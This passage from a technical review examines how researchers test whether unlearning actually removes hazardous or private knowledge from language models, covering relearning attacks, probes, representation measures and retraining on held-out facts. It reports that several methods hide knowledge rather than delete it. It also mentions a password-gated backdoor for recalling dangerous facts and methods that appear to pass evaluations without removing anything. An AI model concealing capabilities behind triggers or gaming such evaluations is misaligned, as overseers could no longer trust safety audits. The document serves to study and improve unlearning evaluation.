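The first kind is a disruption triggered by the subject itself. Shone and Dunlap liken it to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The model's internal computation becomes scrambled when it processes cybersecurity text, but the model works more or less normally on other subjects. 凤凰网 adds that the methods that look most successful on the multiple-choice test belong to this group.

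*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* had reported the same pattern in 2024. It described RMU as flooding the residual stream with "junk" in hazardous contexts, which makes the model incoherent. A significant proportion of the original knowledge remained under the junk, but not all of it, so RMU seems to damage some of the knowledge and hide the rest.

The second kind blocks the answer near the output. According to 凤凰网, four methods work this way: gradient ascent, NPO, a simplified variant called SimNPO, and TAR, which its designers meant to withstand retraining. The answer seems to form partway through the layers, and then the last layers suppress it crudely, with a group of neurons that respond to all kinds of text firing 3 to 50 times as strongly as before, and up to hundreds of times with TAR. This is a side effect of training that rewards a low score no matter how the model reaches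 it, rather than deliberate concealment by the model.

Reading intermediate layers should catch an answer that forms and then disappears, but it should do worse on subject-triggered disruption, because the scrambling may begin before any answer has formed. Comparing answer texts has a similar weakness. For two of the methods in the study, the correct answer came first only 32% to 47% of the time, although evidence from inside those models indicated that much more of the knowledge had survived. So we can't conclude that the nine models outside the count of 14 lost the knowledge, because this measurement may have missed it in some of them.

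### Measuring change across the whole model

While the neuron study examines what happened to particular answers, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; later at ICML 2026) measures how much unlearning changes a model's representations in general. It compares the original and altered models' activations on the same text, layer by layer.

Two of their measures use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. PCA similarity compares those directions before and after unlearning, and a value near 1 means that they have hardly turned. PCA shift tracks how far the activations have moved. A third measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the arrangement of the inputs relative to one another. In its common linear form, with $X$ and $Y$ as the two models' activations after subtracting the averages,

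$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA equals 1 if the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale. The fourth, Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. The ICML version adds a summary number, the mean PCA distance.

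They pair these measures with a behavioural test. Let $E$ be performance on some task, $\theta_0$ the original model, $\theta_u$ the unlearned one and $\theta_r$ the same model after brief retraining. Forgetting is reversible if

$$E(\theta_u)\ll E(\theta_r)\approx E(\theta_0)$$

and irreversible if

$$E(\theta_u)\approx E(\theta_r)\ll E(\theta_0).$$

It is catastrophic if the model's other abilities collapse as well. Combining the two gives four regimes:

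| | Other abilities survive | Other abilities collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Performance returns | Reversible | Reversible catastrophic |
| Performance stays low | Irreversible | Irreversible catastrophic |

The goal of knowledge removal is the lower left cell. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that this outcome is exceptionally hard to reach and describes one case that seemed to qualify.

The 2025 version shows the contrast clearly in experiments where Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, unlearned scientific abstracts and computer code, either in one request or in a hundred consecutive requests. The figures are the percentage of tokens predicted correctly. The random-label method trains the model on wrong answers.

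| Yi-6B | Forget set, unlearned | Retained text, unlearned | Forget set, retrained | Retained text, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9 | 65.5 | – | – |
| One request, gradient ascent | 60.3 | 50.9 | 76.9 | 65.5 |
| One request, NPO | 75.2 | 62.7 | 77.0 | 65.1 |
| 100 requests, random labels, small steps | 0.1 | 0.4 | 80.8 | 65.3 |
| 100 requests, random labels, larger steps | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 2.8 |

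After unlearning, the last two models both get almost nothing right, but brief retraining restores one completely and leaves the other useless. Xu and colleagues found that the recoverable models had kept most of their internal structure, while the unrecoverable ones had not. They argue on theoretical grounds that a small change to weights near the output can ruin predictions while leaving the underlying features in place. This fits Shone and Dunlap's later finding of blocking near the output.

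The results in mathematics were similar. Gradient ascent reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's score on a set of school problems from 80.1% to zero, and retraining brought it back to 83.2%. With a learning rate ten times as high, the score recovered only to 1.1%.

Membership inference was a poor indicator of any of this. After the most aggressive gradient ascent on Yi-6B, retraining brought the membership score back to slightly above its original value (74.5 against 70.8), but the model still predicted only 2.1% of the forget set's tokens correctly.

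Recovery after collapse is weaker evidence that specific knowledge survived than it first appears. Brief retraining couldn't teach a model English from scratch, so a rise from 0.4% to 65.3% on retained text means the model's general ability had survived, but not necessarily its knowledge of the particular abstracts. In the single-request tests, the team retrained on the forget set itself, which can teach the material afresh. After a hundred requests, several models ended up better on the forget set than the original had been, so they must have learned something new. The team also tried retraining on retained or unrelated text, where new learning is a much less plausible explanation for recovery on the forget set.

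High similarity on the representation measures can show that a collapse was shallow, but not that a narrow piece of knowledge is still present. Activations reflect grammar, topic, style and everything else a model tracks, and a handful of facts makes up very little of that. A model that had truly lost only Quintel's birthplace would still have a CKA close to 1.

### Auditing by information decomposition

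For a more specific measurement, the tester has to choose what information to look for. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) tested for membership by training linear probes to tell from a model's activations whether a text belonged to the forget set. On TOFU and MUSE, the probes could still do this after every major unlearning method the researchers tested.

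They then asked how much of that information the model had before and kept afterwards. Mutual information, $I(Y;Z)$, is the number of bits that activations $Z$ provide about a label $Y$. With two equally common labels, the most it can be is 1 bit. A probe that makes errors at rate $e$ guarantees at least

$$I(Y;Z)\ge 1-h(e),\qquad h(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e),$$

so a 10% error rate implies at least 0.53 bits. (Goel and colleagues print a looser version of this result, known as Fano's inequality, which with only two labels never rises above zero and so guarantees nothing.)

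Let $B$ be the activations of the original model and $U$ those of the unlearned one. Partial information decomposition splits what each provides into a shared part, $I_\cap$, and a part of its own:

$$I(Y;B)=I^{B}_{\text{uniq}}+I_\cap,\qquad I(Y;U)=I^{U}_{\text{uniq}}+I_\cap.$$

Goel and colleagues call $I^{B}_{\text{uniq}}$ unlearned knowledge, because only the original model has it, and they call $I_\cap$ residual knowledge. To estimate this shared part, they fit one logistic regression to each model's final hidden layer and force the two regressions to make the same predictions. Any information about membership that these predictions capture must be available in both models.

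These are the results for Llama on TOFU. Gradient difference is gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

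Every method passes on forget quality, but they differ clearly in residual knowledge and rank in the same order on Gemma and Qwen, the other two models tested. Residual knowledge also predicts how well further training recovers the removed knowledge, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for Min-K%++, the membership score that Jia and colleagues used.

The numbers look rough. All five methods start from the same original model, so by the first equation the second and third columns should add up to the same total in each row, but they add up to 0.63 for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU. The ranking may well hold, but a difference of a tenth of a bit between two methods is weak evidence that they really differ.

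Goel and colleagues also used the probes as a filter. If both probes predict with high confidence that a question concerns the forget set, the model declines to answer. This raised the forget quality of the RMU model from 0.72 to 0.83 without removing anything further from its weights.

### What a probe can miss

RMU has the lowest residual knowledge in the table, but *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), which uses WMDP, found that it was one of the methods with the largest accuracy gains after retraining. RMU had brought Zephyr's accuracy close to chance, and retraining raised it by almost 28 percentage points. In general, the methods that looked best before retraining had the largest gains after it. Not every gain reflected recovered knowledge, since in one case retraining partly repaired a model that had broken down altogether.

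The two studies used different data and models, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But a probe is likely to underrate what RMU leaves behind, because it reads the activations that a model produces on forget-set text, which RMU scrambles. The weights could still hold the knowledge even if a linear classifier can't detect it in those activations. Given what *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* found, the near-chance results of Li and colleagues' probes are weak evidence about whether the knowledge was removed.

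Goel and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound, and argue that this suits an audit because a high score is then enough to fail a model. That is fair, but a low score doesn't justify passing it, because the probe may have missed information. A tester can try earlier layers or a nonlinear probe, but neither will find information that becomes detectable only after the weights change.

### What a probe can find that the model doesn't use

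A layer of a large model may have 4,096 activations. A linear probe trained on a few hundred examples therefore has more adjustable numbers than examples, and can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Its accuracy on those examples is no evidence that the model retains the knowledge. Even on new examples, the probe may succeed for the wrong reason. If a tester trains it on questions about Mara Quintel labelled "Lisbon", then tests it on other questions about Quintel, the probe can succeed just by detecting her name, because the tester's labels already linked her to Lisbon.

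One remedy is to keep all questions about Quintel out of the probe's training, so that the probe has to learn from other authors how to recognize a Lisbon birthplace. Another is to assign each author a random city, train the same probe on those labels, and measure its accuracy. If it is nearly as accurate as it was with the true cities, it has learned the task from its labels and not from the model.

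The best control is a retrained reference model. Quintel's name is just as visible in its activations, so a probe that relies on names should work there too. The reference model scored only 0.002 bits, which is good evidence that Goel and colleagues' probes were detecting a trace of training and not just sorting names. Studying neurons avoids part of the problem because nobody trains neurons for the test, but someone still has to choose which ones to examine and interpret what they add.

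None of these controls shows that the model uses what the probe finds. To test that, a researcher can shift the activations from the direction the probe associates with Lisbon towards the one it associates with Madrid, and see whether the model's answers about Quintel change. If they don't, the information is present but unused. The researcher also needs to try shifts in random directions for comparison, since a large enough shift in any direction will change what a model writes.

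The choice of label matters most when measuring retained capability. Goel and colleagues' probes detect whether a text was in the forget set. A model could retain that trace of Quintel and still fail to produce her birthplace or her age when her first novel appeared. The trace may be enough to matter to a person who has asked for their data to be deleted, but for someone worried about what a model can do, it is only a reason to test further. Goel and colleagues name specific sensitive attributes as the next thing to look for.

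## Training on some facts and testing on others: Deeb and Roger

Retraining on the forget set, as in some of the Yi-6B tests, can teach a model the removed material again. If a tester trains an unlearned model on a sentence that gives Mara Quintel's year of birth and the model then answers 1950, it may have either retained the year or learned it from that sentence. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger proposed distinguishing these cases by training the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others.

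Other testers tried to limit the problem by retraining for only a few steps or on only a few examples. Deeb and Roger object that this approach has no reliable baseline. If an answer returns after 50 steps, we can't tell from that number whether the model remembered the fact or learned it during retraining. A developer can also make a model slow to train without removing anything from it.

### Splitting the removed facts

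The test needs facts that the model knows and that are independent, meaning that someone who knew all but one still couldn't guess the last. The tester divides them at random into two groups, T for training and V for validation. The developer makes the model unlearn both groups. The tester then trains the unlearned model on T and measures its accuracy on V. Deeb and Roger call this retraining on T, or RTT.

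Suppose a model has unlearned the birth years of 100 unrelated authors, including Quintel. The tester trains it on the birth years of 80 of them, then asks for those of Quintel and the other 19. The 80 years give no clue to the remaining 20, so if the model gets most of the 20 right, those years must still have been in its weights.

Retraining can work this way because a method that only hides facts may do so through a general habit, such as avoiding the right answer to any question about a birth year. Training on T breaks the habit, and the facts in V come back too. A good unlearning method $U$ should therefore keep accuracy on V low even against the best attack that anyone can build from T:

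$$U^*=\arg\min_{U}\;\max_{\text{Attack}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(T,V)}\Big[\mathrm{Accuracy}_V\big(\mathrm{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big].$$

Deeb and Roger mainly studied one attack, retraining, so a different attack might recover more than they did.

### Removal as zero mutual information

The World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948. Imagine a world in which it was founded in 1949 and all the training text gave that year instead. If a developer had truly removed the founding year, the weights after unlearning should not differ predictably between the two worlds. They may differ because training involves chance, but not because the answer is different. With $Y$ as the answer and $\theta$ as the trained weights, Deeb and Roger define removal as

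$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is again mutual information, measured in bits.

The definition covers only what a model can't guess. Anyone who knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and a model doesn't have to lose that ability. A model retrained on text that never gives the year would satisfy the definition, so the test can provide evidence about removal even without a retrained reference model.

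Nobody can train a model in both worlds for every fact, so accuracy on V serves as a substitute. Fano's inequality, which also applied to the probes in Goel and colleagues' audit, connects the two. If a question has four equally likely options and the model answers with accuracy $a$, the weights must contain at least

$$2-h(a)-(1-a)\log_2 3$$

bits about the answer, out of a possible 2. Accuracy of 80% guarantees about 0.96 bits. Accuracy of 25% guarantees nothing.

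Even true removal has limited value against someone who has the removed material. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that zero mutual information at release does not guarantee that a model will relearn the material slowly.

### The four sets of facts

Deeb and Roger prepared four datasets, each with five groups of 157 questions. In each dataset, four groups (628 questions) formed T and the fifth formed V.

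- Years asks when major events of the 20th century happened, such as the release of Pac-Man in 1980.
- MMLU takes questions from the general knowledge exam and sorts its subjects into ten categories that overlap little. Four categories formed T, one formed V, and the other five served as the retain set.
- WMDP-Deduped keeps 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. The team removed questions that test a skill and questions that resemble one another, with a filter so strict that most of the discarded questions were probably fine.
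- Random Birthdays pairs random names with random birth years. No model knows these, so the team first fine-tuned the model on them.

Random Birthdays fits the definition most literally, because the answers really are random.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on random incorrect answers. The last method trains the model on sentences that state each wrong option as a fact.

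Deeb and Roger had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as plain sentences for unlearning, and used the four-choice questions for retraining and testing. The change of format shouldn't matter, because unlearning is supposed to remove a fact however someone asks for it. To limit the damage from unlearning, they included in the main results only models whose accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5% of its original value, for example from 60% to 57%.

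For each unlearned model, Deeb and Roger tried several retraining settings and kept the highest accuracy on V. Choosing the highest score makes sense in a search for hidden knowledge, but because the scores are noisy, it gives a result that is slightly too high on average. They averaged the results over two choices of V and estimated the margin of error at no more than about 5.5 percentage points.

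### How much came back

Deeb and Roger summarise each result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining on T}}{\text{original model's accuracy on V after retraining on T}}.$$

The original model goes through the same retraining because practice with the question format can raise its score too. For the three datasets of facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so most of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed was still in the weights.

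If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned model 70.4%, the recovery rate is 70.4/80, or 88%. But a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%. If the original model scored only 50%, guessing would give a recovery rate of 50%. The rate therefore means little without the raw accuracies. Subtracting the 25 points for guessing from both scores in the first example gives 45.4/55, or about 83%, so 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge returned.

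On Years, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but retraining on T still restored high accuracy on V. The cap on damage therefore doesn't explain why the methods failed to remove the facts. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger (2024) concluded that current unlearning is more like training a model to refuse than like removing information.

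For the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and random incorrect answers had rates below 35%. The original model knew nearly all these birthdays, so this corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 35%, not far above guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which further training can easily undo. If so, tests such as TOFU and MUSE, which add facts by fine-tuning and then remove them, may make unlearning look better than it is. Deeb and Roger caution that they tried only one set of such facts.

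Deeb and Roger later corrected this result. In the first version of the birthdays data, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining seemed to recover the birthdays too. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, the team replaced the duplicates, and the recovery largely disappeared for two of the three methods. Roger's essay, written before the correction, reports that no technique came close to halving accuracy on any of the four datasets.

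### A harder case

Retraining on T should work well on a model that hides birthdays in general, but it might fail on one that hides only certain people's birthdays. Deeb and Roger built a model of the latter kind to find out.

Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the first half of Llama's layers on random birthdays, with the second half frozen, until accuracy reached 98%. Then they froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second half to unlearn the birthdays. The layers that had learned the birthdays did not change during unlearning, so the information was certainly still there. The retain set consisted of other people's random birthdays, which forced the model to treat the two groups of people differently.

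Getting the model to do this took many attempts, but it eventually scored 35% on the birthdays to forget and 82% on those to keep. Retraining on T quickly raised the first figure to 83%, about the same as the score on the birthdays to keep. This is good evidence that the test can detect fairly selective hiding, though Deeb and Roger note that an artificial case may be a poor guide to natural ones.

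Deeb and Roger also tried the test on RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After they searched more widely for retraining settings, the retrained RepNoise model was about as accurate on V as the retrained original model.

### Whether T can teach V

The argument fails if training on T teaches the model something about V. Deeb and Roger checked this for the birthdays by retraining a Llama model that had never seen any of them. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, or about 49 right answers out of 157, where guessing would give about 39. Because this was the best of several runs, luck could explain much of the difference.

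Deeb and Roger couldn't run the same check on the other datasets, because Llama already knew those facts from pretraining. So the highest recovery rates come from datasets without a direct check of independence, and two methods resisted recovery on the dataset that passed. A sceptic could argue that retraining had taught some of the answers on Years or WMDP-Deduped.

That can't be the whole explanation, because RMU also failed on the birthdays, and on MMLU the four categories in T came from different subjects than the one in V. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on unlearned material from either biology or cybersecurity also brought back knowledge in the other, an even wider gap between training and test. Fine-tuning on biology questions can hardly teach a model the answers to cybersecurity questions, but it can undo a method of hiding knowledge that affects both subjects.

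Other datasets do fail the independence requirement. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU and had no earlier training on these authors, yet its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. Feng and colleagues attribute this to patterns that the authors share, which is plausible given how alike GPT-4 made them. But the set has ten questions per author, so unless the team kept each author's questions on the same side of the split, some of the gain may have come from training on other questions about the same author.

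Questions about unrelated facts can also share a pattern that helps a model guess the answer. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, examined 28 cybersecurity questions after a similar attack. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions where retraining had raised accuracy, but in only one of the other seven (14%). Retraining may have taught the model to prefer long answers, although the second group is very small.

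Measured recovery also depends on the answer format. After Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on biology questions, the models recovered their original accuracy at choosing a letter. Recovery was much weaker when the team instead compared the probabilities of the answer texts, especially for models unlearned with NPO. Deeb and Roger scored only four-choice questions, so their recovery rates show that a model can pick out the right answer, but not necessarily that it could write the answer without being given the options.

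### When nothing comes back

If accuracy on V stays near 25%, the unlearning method has passed a harder test than ordinary questioning, but the facts may still be in the weights. Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model, since recovering the facts in T would then not help recover those in V.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which the effect of retraining depended on the training text. After an edit suppressed a memorised secret, fifty steps of training on other text from the same domain never raised the secret's probability above 0.0026, but a single step on the secret itself restored it. That step may have taught the secret afresh, so neither result shows whether the edit had removed it.

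The discussion below Roger's essay notes that retraining on T could miss facts that are still in the weights. If someone found a way to make models truly resistant to fine-tuning, a developer could train a model to recall dangerous facts only when the prompt contained a password. The discussion also considers the opposite error, in which the test suggests that a model retained facts that had been removed. Removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a gap so distinctive that a little Harry Potter text would let the model fill in the rest. The reply was that such a gap would itself be a risk, because a person or the model might use it to work out what was missing.

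The test also covers only separate facts. Deeb and Roger say that it can't evaluate the removal of a capability such as programming, because practice on one set of programming tasks helps with any other. Roger is more hopeful in his essay. He points out that writing Python requires knowing its syntax, and that a developer could remove such knowledge and test for it much like other facts. But he also accepts that removing information can't stop a model from applying permitted knowledge to a forbidden purpose.

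### Later results with the same test

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, used all four datasets to test a new method called KUnBR. They believe that ordinary unlearning changes a few "cover layers" that mask knowledge stored elsewhere. KUnBR looks for the blocks of layers with the largest gradients on the forget set, puts each block back into the original model, and unlearns it there, where no cover layer can do the masking. These are some of their results for Llama 3, as accuracy in per cent before and after retraining on T:

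| Facts | Original model | RMU | NPO | KUnBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Birthdays | 99.3 | 36.3 → 88.5 | 71.3 → 78.3 | 36.9 → 43.9 |
| WMDP-Deduped | 65.6 | 29.9 → 64.9 | 35.6 → 58.4 | 29.2 → 38.8 |
| Years | 63.2 | 24.2 → 68.3 | 26.5 → 67.7 | 25.9 → 36.0 |
| MMLU | 54.7 | 24.8 → 49.0 | 31.2 → 38.8 | 16.5 → 28.0 |

Guo and colleagues define recovery as the second score minus the first. On the birthdays, NPO and KUnBR both have a recovery of 7.0 points, but the NPO model had lost relatively little at first and still answered most of the birthday questions correctly at the end. A method that removes little knowledge leaves little to recover, so this measure should also be reported with the raw accuracies.

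On Years, the retrained RMU model scored above the original model's 63.2%. Retraining must have improved something besides access to the removed facts, probably skill with the format. For this reason, Deeb and Roger also retrain the original model.

The results also cast doubt on the idea that methods can easily remove facts added by fine-tuning. Gradient difference, which had done well on the birthdays in the 2024 experiment, ended at 80.2% accuracy after retraining here. The two runs aren't closely comparable, because gradient difference had only brought accuracy down to 64.9% before retraining. But with plain gradient ascent, accuracy rose from 23.5% before retraining to 87.2% after.

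*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports a similar test of several well-known methods, with 1,020 WMDP biology questions for retraining and 255 for testing. None of the methods prevented recovery once the attacker had tried enough learning rates, though some slowed it at low learning rates only. The original model scored 51% on the test questions, but the attack stopped only when accuracy passed 60% or the model's general language ability deteriorated. Any score above 51% must therefore include some new learning or practice with the format. The experiment also used ordinary WMDP questions, which overlap more than those in WMDP-Deduped.

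### CIR

Sondej and Yang think unlearning fails because it damages general concepts rather than the facts it targets. Unlearning can make a model less likely to say that the capital of France is Paris by removing that fact or by damaging the model's concept of a capital. In their example, unlearning the Paris fact also weakened the model's recall that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as much as it weakened recall of the Paris fact itself. Unlearning biology facts may also damage general biological concepts. Retraining on other biology facts would then repair those concepts and make the supposedly forgotten facts accessible again.

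Their method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), tries to leave the shared concepts alone. Training changes a weight matrix by multiplying the activations that enter it by the gradients at its output. CIR first removes from both whatever is common across the forget set. For an activation $a$, with $m$ as the average activation scaled to length 1 and $p_1,\dots,p_k$ as the main directions in which activations vary,

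$$a'=a-(a\cdot m)\,m,\qquad a_{\text{pure}}=a'-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot p_i)\,p_i.$$

Sondej and Yang removed 24 such directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients. The remaining components should be specific to each fact. They combined this filter with a new training objective called MLP breaking. It pushes the outputs of the model's MLP modules, which store most of its factual knowledge, away from their original directions.

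Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions. As in the 2024 design, they unlearned all the facts, retrained on 80% and tested on the other 20%. They stopped CIR when the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. The competing methods achieved almost nothing within that limit, so the researchers raised it to 3% for those methods. Even so, CIR reduced post-retraining accuracy 80 times as much as the best competitor in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity.

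These multiples are large partly because the competing method barely lowered accuracy. If one method lowers accuracy by 0.3 points and another by 24, the second reduction is 80 times as large. The test sets were also small, since 20% of 112 questions is about 22.

Sondej and Yang also offer an explanation for Deeb and Roger's results. In 50 unlearning runs, they found that retraining usually restored the accuracy lost after general performance had worsened by 0.1%, but not the accuracy lost before that point. On this view, the methods in the 2024 experiment failed because a 5% cap allowed too much damage to general performance. The explanation is plausible, but Sondej and Yang chose the 0.1% threshold by trial and error to fit the pattern. They also describe the 5% cap as a limit on the rise in loss, but it limited the drop in accuracy, so the two percentages aren't on the same scale.

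Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested CIR independently and added a method of their own, minor component unlearning (MCU). Where CIR filters the weight updates, MCU removes the main directions from the activations that the training objective compares. These are some of their results, again as accuracy before and after retraining on T:

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
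|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 30.7 → 37.4 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

Sondej and Yang's combination held up well, though its cybersecurity score still rose by 17 points. Adding CIR to RMU helped greatly on Years but little on WMDP, so CIR alone was not enough. The models that used both CIR and MLP breaking also kept more of their general ability. They scored 64% to 65% on MMLU, about the same as the original, while the RMU models fell to between 46% and 57%.

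The low scores in the last row also suggest that T and V are independent. If models could learn much about V from T, the models in that row should have done so, since their general ability was intact. But one of them finished retraining at 26.4% in biology, so the RMU models' recovery probably came from knowledge they already had.

It is less clear that the last row shows removal. Xiao and colleagues explain their success with a simplified model of retraining. In a direction where activations have variance $\sigma_k^2$, the share of the unlearning that $n$ steps of retraining undo is about

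$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,n},$$

where $c$ is a constant. If retraining undoes 95% of the change in one direction, it undoes only about 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. MCU works in these low-variance directions, which Xiao and colleagues associate with individual facts. They also argue that even unlimited retraining on T could not reliably restore them, because the corrections for different facts average out. That would make MCU resistant to this attack whether it had erased the facts or only hidden each one separately, which is the case that Deeb and Roger expected their test to miss.

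## How fast knowledge comes back: relearning and distillation experiments

A model that has lost some knowledge should need about as much training to learn it as a model that never had it. If it needs less, its weights still held something useful. Researchers call this head start "savings". *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes it in speech models that learned German and then lost it after switching to another language, as a child adopted abroad might. These models relearned German in fewer steps than models that had never heard it. The advantage shrank most when the researchers swapped early layers between the two groups, so much of what remained of the German was probably in those layers.

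Deeb and Roger tested whether removed facts return after retraining on text that can't teach them. A test of relearning speed can instead use text that teaches the removed material, as long as a model without the knowledge trains on the same text for comparison. Such a test therefore also works for broad abilities, such as a language or multiplication, which don't divide into independent facts.

### Scoring a relearning curve

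In a relearning test, the tester trains the altered model briefly on a little text and measures its performance along the way. The tester can report either the performance after a set amount of training or the amount of training needed to reach a set level of performance.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a test with a fixed amount of training. The researchers trained each unlearned model on 40 of 400 TOFU questions for 64 steps, and took measurements after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. If $p_t$ is the probability of the recorded answers after $t$ steps, $p_0$ its value just after unlearning and $p_{\text{original}}$ its value before unlearning, the recovery is

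$$y_t=\frac{p_t-p_0}{p_{\text{original}}-p_0}.$$

The final score is the average height of this curve. Each interval between measurements counts equally, so the first 8 steps get more than half of the weight. The 400 test questions include the 40 used for training, so a model that learned those 40 perfectly and recovered nothing else would end with a recovery of about 0.1.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, a survey of the field, describe measures of the training needed. If $r(\theta)$ is the number of training batches a model needs to come within a chosen margin of the original accuracy, the Anamnesis Index is

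$$\frac{r(\theta_u)}{r(\theta_r)},$$

where $\theta_u$ is the unlearned model and $\theta_r$ the retrained reference. A value near 1 suggests successful unlearning, and a value well below 1 suggests that information remains. If the unlearned model needs 20 batches and the reference needs 200, the index is 0.1.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, use the whole curve. They add up the model's remaining error at every step of relearning:

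$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[\mathrm{error}(\theta_t)-\mathrm{error}(\theta^{*})\big],$$

where $\theta_t$ is the model after $t$ steps and $\theta^{*}$ is a model fully trained on the forget set. They treat a longer delay as better, and their unlearning method tries to lengthen it, partly by adding noise to the weights. For a simple class of loss functions, they prove an upper limit on the delay: the model's excess loss at the start, multiplied by a factor for how difficult the loss is to minimise. Both can rise because a developer has damaged the model or made it hard to train, so a long delay doesn't prove that the knowledge has gone. The Anamnesis Index would reveal an extreme case by rising far above 1, but a model that kept some knowledge and also became harder to train could still score close to 1.

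### Comparing with a model that never knew

Without a reference model, even a large recovery can be misleading evidence of hidden knowledge. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports tests on image classifiers that had to forget one class. Models unlearned by fine-tuning recognised almost none of the forgotten pictures, but after an existing relearning test called PRA, their accuracy on those pictures averaged 59% over ten classes. Models retrained without the class went from 0% to an average of 70% under the same test, so PRA itself must have supplied what it seemed to recover.

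The opposite result appears in work on TOFU by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They measured extraction strength, which is roughly the share of a recorded answer that the model can complete exactly when given the rest. These are some of the scores for a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights:

| Model | Before relearning | After training on retained data | After training on retained and forgotten data |
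|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |

The training hardly changed the reference, even when it included forgotten data, so it was too short to teach the answers to a model that had never seen them. Nearly all of RMU's rise must therefore have come from what was already in the weights. Gradient ascent had badly damaged the model's general performance, and some of the rise in that row came from training on retained data, which repaired the damage. But a repaired model that had lost the answers should have ended near the reference's 0.063, well below 0.284.

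Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found the same contrast in image classifiers. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten examples was about 50%, and training on retained examples alone brought it back to nearly 100%. A model retrained from scratch without the forgotten examples showed no such recovery.

The reference model also needs the same general training as the unlearned model. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on ordinary games but gave them no training signal for replies to check. When they restored that signal, these models learned the replies with less than 1% of the training tokens that a new model needed, or 3.1% to 7.5% counting a warm-up phase without that signal. Someone who compared them with a new model might conclude that they already had the skill.

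Marosi and Antal tested whether this speed was specific to the real rule by inventing a rule with the correct replies scrambled. New models learned both rules about equally fast, but the partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. They had evidently learned from other chess positions much of what they needed to answer a check.

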